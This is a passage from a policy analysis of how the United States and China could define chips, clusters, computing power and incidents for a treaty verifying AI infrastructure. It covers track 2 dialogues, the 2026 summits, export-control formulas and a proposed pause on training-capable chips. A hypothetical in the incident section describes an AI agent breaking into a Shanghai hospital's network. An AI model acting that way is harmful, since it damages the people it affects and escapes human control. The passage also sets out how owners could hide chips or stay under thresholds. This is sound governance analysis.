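That choice would matter at the invented site X, which has 20,000 GPUs and a second hall 12 kilometres away. Suppose the second hall holds 15,000 more, and a treaty requires a declaration for any cluster of more than 30,000. If control means ownership, the halls form one cluster of 35,000 and the owner must declare it. If control means a shared job scheduler, the owner can run the halls on separate schedulers and declare nothing. The dispute would meet all three conditions for blocking inspections,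 because the owner could not write a declaration without knowing which definition applies, the definition determines whether the cluster must be declared, and the owner gains from any delay.

The lists are also little help in defining "training". The American description of the AI lifecycle includes "continuous training and updates" after an AI system is deployed. The Chinese entry on the lifecycle uses "verification" only in the engineering sense, as a stage between developing a system and deploying it. If a translator carried that meaning into a treaty, inspectors would be testing whether a model worked properly.

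The essays CISS published in June 2026 do not fill these gaps. Lu Chuanying contrasts America's concentration on frontier models with what he calls China's "general-purpose infrastructure path", and repeatedly mentions data centres and computing power without defining either. Sun Chenghao names verification as one of the arms-control difficulties that complicate talks on AI and nuclear weapons, but suggests that track 2 experts could begin to define which strategic systems, beyond nuclear weapons, humans must control.

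At the webinar in 2025, Lu said that states had spent years discussing responsible behaviour in cyberspace but, without the technology to verify it, ended up accusing each other of breaking the norms. He thought the AI talks had made a better start because they were more technical. That is true of the talks on safety in general, but the glossaries don't yet extend this technical approach to anything an inspector could count.

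### Other track 2 talks

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has counted 12 track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West. Their participants can overlap. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, spoke at a dinner during the Brookings–CISS round in Munich in February 2025. Two weeks later he was in the Chinese delegation to another China–US track 2 dialogue on AI, this time under the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, according to Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025). Such overlap could help carry a definition from one forum to the next, but it also means that the dialogues may test an idea on fewer people than their number suggests.

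At least one dialogue has produced a joint text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). It came out of the dialogue's eighth meeting, held in Beijing in October 2025, where former officials, academics and people from industry discussed semiconductors among other subjects. The text shows that American and Chinese experts can agree on a common document, but a statement of shared views is easier to write than a definition that determines which buildings inspectors may enter.

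CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, also held four dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises them. The participants worked through cases such as a military AI system that misidentifies a civilian ship, and discussed measures to build confidence between armed forces. They did not discuss how to verify AI infrastructure.

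The International Dialogues on AI Safety have gone further on verification. They bring together prominent computer scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who sign the statements as individuals. The group's Beijing statement of March 2024 called for governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, but did not specify the thresholds. Registration would be domestic, with each government overseeing only its own developers.

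Six months later, the Venice statement proposed international funds for research on AI safety and verification. The signatories wanted methods that would let a state check a developer's safety claims without exposing the developer's secrets. They hoped states might eventually use such methods on each other, including to check declarations of "significant" training runs. The possible methods they named were independent audits, software records and security features on chips. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group called for globally verifiable red lines on the behaviour of AI systems.

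Of all these results, the Venice statement comes nearest to an inspection regime for AI infrastructure, since it sets out what to declare and several ways to check the declarations. But it uses the word "significant", which caused trouble in SALT I, where it had no numerical definition for missiles. The scientists did not need to fix a number because they were proposing a research programme, but a government filing a declaration would need one.

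No track 1.5 meeting appears to have published a result on verifying AI infrastructure. The China–Europe group has recommended inviting representatives from defence, foreign policy and governance institutions as observers. If serving officials came in a private capacity, that dialogue would become track 1.5, and its members could find out whether a proposed wording had any chance with the people who would have to apply it. (Engineers have held workshops on the technical side of verification, which is a different activity from agreeing on terms.)

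### What participants claim and what sceptics reply

The years of discussion in the Brookings–CISS dialogue may have helped to produce a commitment by two presidents, but nobody has published evidence from inside either government that they did. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a principle on which the dialogue's two teams had already agreed. Forrest said that this progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". That is unlikely, because Brookings reported the teams' agreement on nuclear weapons in the spring of 2024, before either glossary came out.

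Kahl and Xiao made more modest claims at the webinar. Kahl said the dialogue had revealed the agreement on nuclear launch decisions. Xiao thought the experts had come to understand and trust one another, but said tension between the two countries had limited their progress. New American sanctions made each conversation harder. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who worked on the glossary, said it was valuable because it showed why the two sides define things differently, and she did not treat agreement as the only measure of success. The two entries on clusters support her view, though neither team seems to have drawn attention to them.

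Ryan Hass of Brookings, who has worked in government, says he has heard officials and others doubt that outsiders can contribute much. His colleague R. David Edelman responds in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials rarely have time for a 100-hour dialogue or a 50-page study, and that outside experts can explore ideas that governments remain free to disown. He describes the talks as based on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

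Deniability makes it easier to try out a definition, but it also makes the results hard to judge, because governments need not disclose whether they used an idea or where they got it. Most of the evidence for the dialogue's influence therefore comes from the people who run it. Tsinghua CISS carries out research for China's foreign ministry, among others, so its experts can get a definition to officials, but this doesn't show that the officials will use it.

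Dong herself gives a reason to doubt that exchanging definitions will settle much. In an article published by Tsinghua CISS, she argues that uncertainty about AI risk turns its assessment into "strategic gamesmanship". American talk of existential risk from frontier models, for example, makes American companies look like essential partners in controlling it. The same could happen with infrastructure. A country with many small data centres would prefer a definition that catches only large ones, and a shared glossary would not change that preference.

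The talks could also do harm. Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Topics for track IIs* that experts may spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or unintentionally reveal what their own side can do. They still consider such talks a promising way to reduce the risks of advanced AI, provided that participants choose their topics carefully. The definition of a "covered chip" should be fairly safe to discuss, since much of it could rest on specifications that manufacturers publish. Defining a "training run" is riskier, because testing a definition requires someone to describe how a developer actually trains a large model, and the people who know this best could also reveal the most.

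## What have the United States and China agreed in official talks?

In 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. By their Shenzhen summit in November 2026, they had also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. None of the texts they published limits AI infrastructure, so there is nothing for either side to declare or for inspectors to check. The texts also define no terms, and the two governments use different names for the technology.

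### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments recognised a need for formal talks in November 2023, and their officials first met on AI in Geneva six months later, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). They issued no joint statement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the summaries that each government published afterwards. The United States called the talks "candid and constructive" and complained about misuse of AI, including by China. China called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. It also wanted the United Nations at the centre of global rules on AI, while the United States seemed wary of words such as "rules" and "standards".

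Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the Geneva talks as mismatched, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. That may be slightly unfair, since Geopolitechs lists China's science and industry ministries among the agencies that took part in a supporting role. But the two countries would need engineers on both sides to define computing power.

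In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese summary of the meeting repeated this position, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. According to the White House, the two leaders also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and to develop it prudently and responsibly. The Geneva channel did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks planned for 2026, still described the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

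Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May China's foreign ministry said they had agreed to start a dialogue between governments, but the White House had not yet formally announced it. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to put on guardrails while the two countries were competing. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more enthusiastic and spoke of a protocol to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors".

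That summer Paul Triolo, an analyst at a consultancy, expected the first talks to seek "some basic terms, like what defines a frontier AI model" (one of the most advanced models), according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related national security incidents, according to the defence magazine War on the Rocks (2026). The results the two governments published after the visit do not define a frontier model.

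Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. CNA reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* that they had also confirmed plans to attend the G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami in December.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints most of the White House's fact sheet on the September summit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list of outcomes, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two governments' passages on AI are so similar that officials probably drafted them together, which makes the differences more interesting.

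| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
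| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Choice of name | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

Some of these hardly matter. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. Neither text specifies who should attend the next exchange. The South Korean news agency Yonhap took that exchange to be the Shenzhen summit itself (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). If so, it was at least partly a conversation between two presidents who also had Taiwan, trade and Iran to discuss.

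Beijing's separate readout of the leaders' conversation, quoted by War on the Rocks, adds that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that "AI must be kept under human control". Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said both leaders had agreed on the first point, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The AI passage in the White House's fact sheet contains neither statement.

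### "Super intelligence"

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound "fake", and he has said that all American government documents will use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The menu of priorities on the White House website had the entry "Lead the World in AI" on the page for the September fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (The White House, 2026). By November the entry read "Lead the World in SI", as on the page for *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (The White House, 2026). Both entries link to the same address, which suggests that the administration has renamed the subject without changing it.

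According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use the new term for "the applicable emerging technologies". Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* concluded that China had neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China attached importance to the American position and respected the American choice of term, according to Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that countries could talk further and "seek consensus", which implies that they had not yet reached one.

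Chinese officials still say "artificial intelligence". One apparent exception is a November report by VOA (2026), the American government's broadcaster, that the Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning had said SI should benefit all humanity. But the report paraphrases her in an English translation of a Mandarin article, so the term was probably VOA's.

Neither government's account of the summit defines "super intelligence", and the phrase "applicable emerging technologies" doesn't specify which technologies are applicable. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability. If a treaty required each party to declare every data centre that trains "SI", the administration's meaning would cover any site that trains any AI model. Under the researchers' meaning, a party could declare nothing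 and say that nobody had built such a system yet. Chinese translators would also have to choose between the two meanings, because the literal translation, *chaoji zhineng*, is a different term from *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese for AI.

The naming dispute should be easy to manage, though agreeing on what the term covers is harder. START I gave its English and Russian terms matching numbers, and negotiators could do the same here, with "super intelligence" in the English text, *rengong zhineng* in the Chinese and one definition for both. They could also leave the term out of most of an infrastructure agreement, since an inspector who counts chips doesn't need to know how intelligent the resulting model is.

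### What counts as an incident?

The September texts do not define "incident" either. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The American proposal in New York concerned "national security" incidents, but the published texts omit those words. The omission could greatly widen the range of incidents the channel covers, or the drafters may just have shortened the phrase.

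The two governments could disagree about when to warn each other. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Shanghai hospital's network and engineers stopped it within an hour, China would surely expect a call, but Washington might see a crime or an embarrassing accident, with no threat to national security. If a Chinese laboratory found during testing that its new model could disable a power grid, and locked the model away, its government could say that no incident had occurred because nothing had happened outside the laboratory. Bessent said before Shenzhen that the two sides would work out how to warn each other about "safety problems", in VOA's paraphrase of a Reuters report. That phrase would probably cover the Chinese model, but "incident" might not.

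Borrowing the term "loss of control" to define an incident would not help, because American and Chinese experts disagree about its meaning too.

A hotline can work without a definition, because each government decides for itself when to call. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. They later set up centres to reduce nuclear risk, and in 2013 extended the centres' work to cyber crises. According to War on the Rocks, Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

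By contrast, if a government has a duty to report every incident, its silence may be a breach, and the other side needs a definition of "incident" to judge whether it is. The phrase "communication channel" does not settle whether the two governments want such a duty. In New York, American officials spoke of notification, but neither of the September texts requires either government to notify the other.

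The channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. After the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* still described the arrangement's scope and operation as unclear. It said the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" the arrangement, which is a weaker commitment than in the September texts, where they agreed to establish it.

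### The guardrails announced after Shenzhen

According to Beijing's account of the Shenzhen summit in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi recommended that the two countries coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The firm agreement between the two countries, reported in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

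On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He described the scope of the agreement in two different ways during the interview. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Only the first version would require a human to be involved when a drone picks a target, because that is a military decision but not the launch of a major operation.

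Either version would go well beyond the Lima commitment to human control, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both governments included the Lima commitment in their own readouts, while the wider promise comes from Bessent's account. Xi did not mention military decisions in his sentence on AI.

Trump told a White House briefing the same day that "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails," as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American public broadcaster NPR. He did not say what the guardrails would require, how they would apply or when the two sides would negotiate them. The announcement was still quite a change from his doubts in May.

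The wording of the phrase "minimum guardrails" is less certain than that of the briefing, because it comes from BigGo Finance, which compiles news from elsewhere. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) attributes the phrase to an interview that Trump gave NBC on 19 November. It also quotes him as saying of the word "minimum" that "we didn't get into the definition". If that quotation is accurate, there is no undisclosed definition.

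A guardrail could be a safety test that each government requires of its own companies, a promise about weapons, or a cap on training runs. A cap would be the most likely of these to need inspectors in data centres, but neither president has said he wants one.

### No limits, declarations or verification

The United States and China have not agreed a limit on AI infrastructure, which would be the first step in the verification cycle. Neither has promised to declare its chips, data centres or training runs to the other, and neither has accepted inspections. According to War on the Rocks, the September arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement and are confidence-building measures, not arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They can reduce the risk of an accidental war, but War on the Rocks warns that negotiating them can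 become an end in itself.

The political conditions for a limit are poor. Trump repeated his opposition to regulating AI at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, two days before he welcomed Xi to the White House, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026). China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. China could still accept a limit that bound the United States equally, but it has little reason to propose one while it is behind.

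Chip export controls also complicate the talks. Beijing protested against them in Geneva, and Brookings lists how they relate to the new dialogue among the questions the two sides still have to address. In practice, Washington has pursued them separately from the dialogue. It tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and neither government's account of the September summit mentions chip export controls.

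Negotiators could keep the two subjects apart in a dialogue about risks, but would struggle to once they discussed declarations. A list of every advanced chip in China, with its location, would help inspectors check compliance with a limit. It would also show American officials which chips had got past their export controls and where to look for the suppliers. China would therefore have reason to resist the list even if it meant to comply with the limit, unless Washington first agreed on how it could use the information.

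## What counts as an AI chip, and how should computing power be measured?

The most detailed official definition of an AI chip comes from American export controls. Chinese negotiators may not welcome it as a starting point, because the United States wrote those controls to limit what China can buy. But the definition is mostly arithmetic, and an inspector could apply it to a chip from either country.

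### The export-control score

AI calculations consist largely of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, a step that engineers call a multiply-accumulate. The American controls give each chip a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length

The bit length is the number of bits in the values the chip multiplies. The formula doubles the multiply-accumulate rate because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Texas Instruments (2023), for example, rates a small vision processor at 2 trillion operations per second because it can do about 1 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. At 8 bits, its TPP is about 16.

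The H100 data sheet from NVIDIA (2023) lists 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips half the multiplications when half of a model's values are zero. Total processing performance (TPP) excludes sparsity, so the speed used is 989.5 trillion and the score is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit values, which gives the same score, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just by working with shorter numbers.

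The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800. It also controls chips that score 1,600 or more if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. A lower tier covers some slower or less dense chips. The density rule prevents manufacturers from avoiding the main threshold simply by dividing a chip into smaller ones. For example, if a manufacturer divides an 810-square-millimetre chip that scores 4,800 into three equal pieces, each piece scores only 1,600, but its density is still 5.93, so the rule covers it.

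Since January 2026, some chips above those thresholds may still go to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score under 21,000 and move data to and from memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post on a vendor's blog, gives scores of 15,832 for the H200 and 20,800 for the MI325X, which puts the MI325X within 1 per cent of the limit.

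The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, although its memory is 43 per cent faster and holds 76 per cent more, which is a large improvement for many AI tasks. The bureau presumably added a second number because TPP doesn't reflect such improvements.

The January rule also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test a sample of the chips before export. This could be a useful precedent for a treaty, because the laboratory measures a chip's performance, so nobody has to trust the maker's data sheet. China is very unlikely to accept an American laboratory's tests of Chinese chips, but the two countries could run the same tests jointly.

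Any formula will also become outdated. Until 2006, the United States rated computers with a measure that counted calculations on short values. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that counting them overstated a machine's scientific capability by up to a factor of two, with no benefit to national security. The 2006 formula excludes these calculations, but modern AI depends on them, so a treaty that had adopted that formula would now mismeasure AI computing power.

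### H100-equivalents and national totals

Researchers often express computing power in H100-equivalents, much as energy statistics use tonnes of oil. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defines the unit as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, "or" a TPP of 15,824. (The score is slightly lower than 15,832 because they round the speed down first.)

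The two halves of that definition give the same result for an H100, but they may not for other chips. A hypothetical chip might do 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 8,000 trillion at 4 bits. It would count as one H100-equivalent by its 16-bit speed but as two by its TPP at 4 bits, which is 32,000. The draft has a rule for a similar problem with training runs. It counts a run's operations either as 16-bit equivalents or without conversion, whichever gives the higher number. The drafters could extend this rule to chips.

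Scher and colleagues define an AI chip as a specialised circuit "designed primarily for AI computations", and they include hardware that somebody could effectively repurpose for that use. They leave a more precise definition to an annex, and the current one would cover the Texas Instruments vision processor, which has a TPP of 16. They admit that no clear line separates AI chips from others, but the treaty doesn't need one because its obligations apply to clusters. A cluster would be monitored if it had more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own a covered cluster.

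The memory limit can be stricter than the limit on computing power. An owner could hold 16 H200s without exceeding the computing limit, but only nine without exceeding the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, because each chip has 141 gigabytes.

Chinese official statistics report national totals of computing power in EFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations per second). The industry ministry's plan of October 2023 aimed for more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025. White papers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the ministry, convert AI computing power to its equivalent in 32-bit number format, while operators of AI computing centres commonly quote 16-bit figures.

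If H100s supplied all 300 EFLOPS, the country would need 303,000 of them at their 16-bit rating. A statistician who converted to 32 bits by halving the 16-bit speed would get about 606,000. Nvidia's data sheet lists 67 trillion operations per second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and at that speed the same total would take about 4.5 million chips. An American official who compared a Chinese total with an American one without checking the number format could be wrong by a factor of 15.

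### How many H100s make 10²⁰ operations per second?

In October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, but the order did not specify a number format. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before this omission led to a dispute.

Dividing the threshold by the speed of one chip gives the number of chips a company could own before it had to report. At 16-bit precision, for example, 10²⁰ ÷ (9.895 × 10¹⁴) is 101,061 chips.

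| H100 rating | Trillion operations per second | Chips needed to reach 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989.5 | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 | about 25,300 |

The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a page about the chips in the university's cluster, lists the same ratings. A company with 60,000 H100s could therefore have honestly concluded that it had nothing to report under the order, while an official using the 8-bit rating could have concluded that the company was breaking the law. The official could even have argued for the sparsity rating, since the order referred to a theoretical maximum.

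Specifying the format would remove most of the uncertainty, but the count would still depend on the chip's version and on which data sheet is used. These figures are for the SXM version of the H100. The PCIe version, which fits an ordinary server slot, is slower, so reaching the threshold at 16 bits would take about 132,000 of them. Another copy of the data sheet, from NVIDIA (2024), rounds the SXM ratings up to 2,000 and 4,000 trillion with sparsity. A cluster of 100,500 chips would exceed the threshold on the rounded figures but fall just short on the unrounded ones. A treaty could avoid this by listing an agreed score for each common chip in an annex. This would be a counting rule, like New START's one warhead per bomber, and the scores would not have to be exact.

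### Chips that are hard to classify

**Gaming and general-purpose chips.** Many chips that can run AI were made for other purposes, or for several at once. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) describes a Chinese company, Moore Threads, whose GPUs serve business computers, gaming and AI inference. The 2023 export rule exempts chips that score under 4,800 if their makers did not design or market them for data centres. But a manufacturer can easily change its marketing, and how gaming cards were marketed will not matter to an inspector who finds a thousand of them in a data centre.

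A definition based only on speed can cover too much. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, scores about 5,300, so 48 of them exceed the computing power of 16 H100s. MIRI's draft counts all the chips in one place together, so an internet café with 50 of these cards would need international monitoring. A commission could exempt internet cafés without much argument, since nobody is worried about them.

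A die is a single piece of silicon, and what a customer buys as one chip may contain several. Each GPU in the NVL72 racks at the invented site X contains two large dies, so an official there who counted dies could answer 40,000, as well as the earlier possible answers of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. The data sheet's figures for the H100 NVL are double those of the SXM version because they describe two linked cards. By contrast, Cerebras makes a single chip out of an entire silicon wafer (AI Central, *Cerebras*). Under a cap on the number of chips, it would count the same as a gaming card.

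Adding up scores makes this dispute unnecessary. American exporters applying for a licence already add the TPP of each integrated circuit to get a total for the shipment, according to the copy of the rules at CustomsMobile. Two dies with a score of 10,000 each add up to 20,000, whether an official counts them as one chip or two.

A chip in storage uses no electricity and needs no cooling, so satellite images of cooling equipment can't reveal it. The 2023 order covered only machines connected by a fast network, which excluded stored chips. MIRI's draft appears to include them, because it covers any set of AI chips above the limit, networked or not. If an owner took 20,000 chips off the network the week before an inspection, they might count only under MIRI's definition.

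The simplest remedy would be to count every chip from the day it leaves the factory until inspectors see it destroyed, as New START counted launchers until a party converted or eliminated them. This would work better for new chips than for those already sold. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges that new production would be considerably easier for governments to track, because a few factories make nearly all high-end chips.

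Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the American limits of the time. According to Phenomenal World (2025), it was slower than the company's best chips, but its advantage at inference made it extremely valuable. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) found that Chinese laboratories had also trained some of the best models of that period on chips below the threshold, including the H20, by improving their software. The same paper found that major Chinese firms were still getting controlled chips, so Chinese progress did not depend on the H20 alone.

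A chip from the startup Taalas is harder still to score. Its HC1 has a finished model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, etched permanently into the silicon. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports the company's claim that it produces about 17,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per second for one user, 74 times as many as an H200. Nobody has published an independent test. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, so the claimed speed implies some 272 trillion operations per second. Even if the values are 8 bits long, that gives a TPP of roughly 2,200, about a seventh of the H200's. (The official score would use the chip's theoretical peak, which is probably higher.)

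Whether that low score is a mistake depends on what the treaty limits. If the parties want to limit training, they can ignore the HC1, because it can't train a new model. If they want to limit how many AI systems each side can run, TPP would seriously understate the chip's capacity.

### The "hardwired pause"

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published a proposal based on this difference between chips. They want the United States and China to stop making "training-capable" chips for perhaps ten years and make "inference-only" chips instead. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could practically train a more advanced one on the new hardware. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus and, with the economist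 Barry Eichengreen, in an op-ed in Mint.

Governments would have to register the existing training-capable chips and check that nobody was training on them. Operators would retire these chips as factories produced enough inference-only chips to replace them. The op-ed allows for internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared work. According to the op-ed, governments could enforce the change because production depends on so few companies. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it gets its mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss.

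#### Can anyone draw the line?

Manufacturers' labels don't reliably distinguish training chips from inference chips. The first two generations of Meta's "Training and Inference Accelerator" focused on inference, according to the Lincoln survey. Amazon named its Inferentia chip after inference, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a blog post by someone who used it for training.

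Holliday proposes making chips useless for training by restricting the operations that training needs. During inference, data passes through the model in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and then stores a new value for each parameter. But the backward pass consists largely of the same multiply-accumulates as the forward pass, so a designer can't leave out that arithmetic without also preventing inference. Training once needed longer values than inference, but researchers have since trained neural networks with 8-bit values, so restricting number formats would help little.

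Current market trends make the proposal harder to carry out. During inference, a system processes the whole prompt at once, then produces the answer one token at a time. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how several manufacturers now use different chips for these two stages. Nvidia pairs its GPUs with chips from Groq, a company whose inference unit it acquired for $20 billion, and Amazon uses its Trainium chips for prompts. The chips that produce the answer may be fairly poor at training, but those that process the prompt are the same chips that developers train on. An inspector who opened a rack sold for inference would find training-capable hardware in half of it, and the pause would need a new chip design to replace that hardware.

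Chips with a fixed model are the clearest case, because nobody can rewrite parameters that are part of the silicon. But the HC1 also has ordinary memory for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that change how a model behaves. Someone could train an adapter on other hardware and load it onto the chip. The chip could then give different answers from the approved model, even though the parameters in the silicon had not changed.

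Everything else needs a numerical threshold. The op-ed defines inference-only chips as those that "cannot be practically used" to train new frontier models. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. If an inference-only chip could train at a fifth of the speed of those chips, a cheater would need 500,000 of them to do the same training in the same time, and a large company might own that many. At a hundredth of the speed, the cheater would need 10 million. Negotiators would have to choose a maximum training speed between these two and agree on a test to measure it.

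The wording also needs care in translation. *暂停前沿AI研发可以如何实现*, the Chinese version by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, translates a "training-capable" chip as one that "has a training function", which sounds like a feature that a chip either has or lacks. It translates "hardwired pause" as *yingxing zanting*, which is closer to "mandatory pause" and omits the reference to hardware.

#### Can anyone check it?

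Inspectors could examine a design before a factory makes it, and a laboratory could test samples, as the American rule for the H200 already requires. But the H200 test confirms what a chip can do, and it is much harder to confirm that a chip can't do something, because a programmer may later find a method the laboratory never tried. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of manufacturing inference-only chips as medium, one to four years away, and expect people to try hard to overcome the restrictions. They think some existing chips may be unsuitable enough for training, for example because they can perform operations only in a fixed order.

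Old chips present a different problem because new designs can't change them. *Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post about a 2026 paper, estimates that a pause is enforceable as long as a forbidden training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Governments would probably miss a smaller amount of hardware even if its owner didn't try to hide it, and active concealment could raise that threshold. Fithian's estimate for Astra is at least ten times the 10,000 figure, which leaves a comfortable margin today. The margin shrinks as developers learn to train with less hardware, and the op-ed concedes that this could make violations easier to hide.

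Even a perfect line would not address some dangers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats restricting inference as a separate capacity that governments may need, to prevent misuse or to stop AI systems from doing uncontrolled AI research. A hardwired pause would permit much inference. Holliday suggests that the chips could be restricted to running models that had passed safety standards, which would help prevent misuse but add another thing to verify.

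### Which of these disputes would block inspections?

Any cap on operations per second would block inspections if it didn't define the number format. The owner of 60,000 H100s couldn't write a declaration that the other side could compare with its own. The cluster would be above the threshold on one reading and below it on another, and the owner would gain from every month that a commission spent on the question. Yet this may be the easiest to settle of the disputes that could block inspections, because negotiators could do it in one line, by specifying 16-bit operations without sparsity or by using TPP.

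Stored chips also meet all three conditions for a blocking dispute, because an owner could keep putting equipment in storage while the commission failed to agree. The rule that a chip counts until it is destroyed would settle the definition, though stored chips would still be hard to find.

The treaty can leave decisions about gaming cards and unfamiliar designs to a commission if it includes a default. Any chip above an agreed score could count as an AI chip until the commission exempts it, which would give the party with the new chip a reason to seek a quick decision. A chip like the HC1 may score too low to trigger the default, so the treaty would need a separate procedure for adding it. The parties could still declare the chips they already own, most of which are common models with published ratings.

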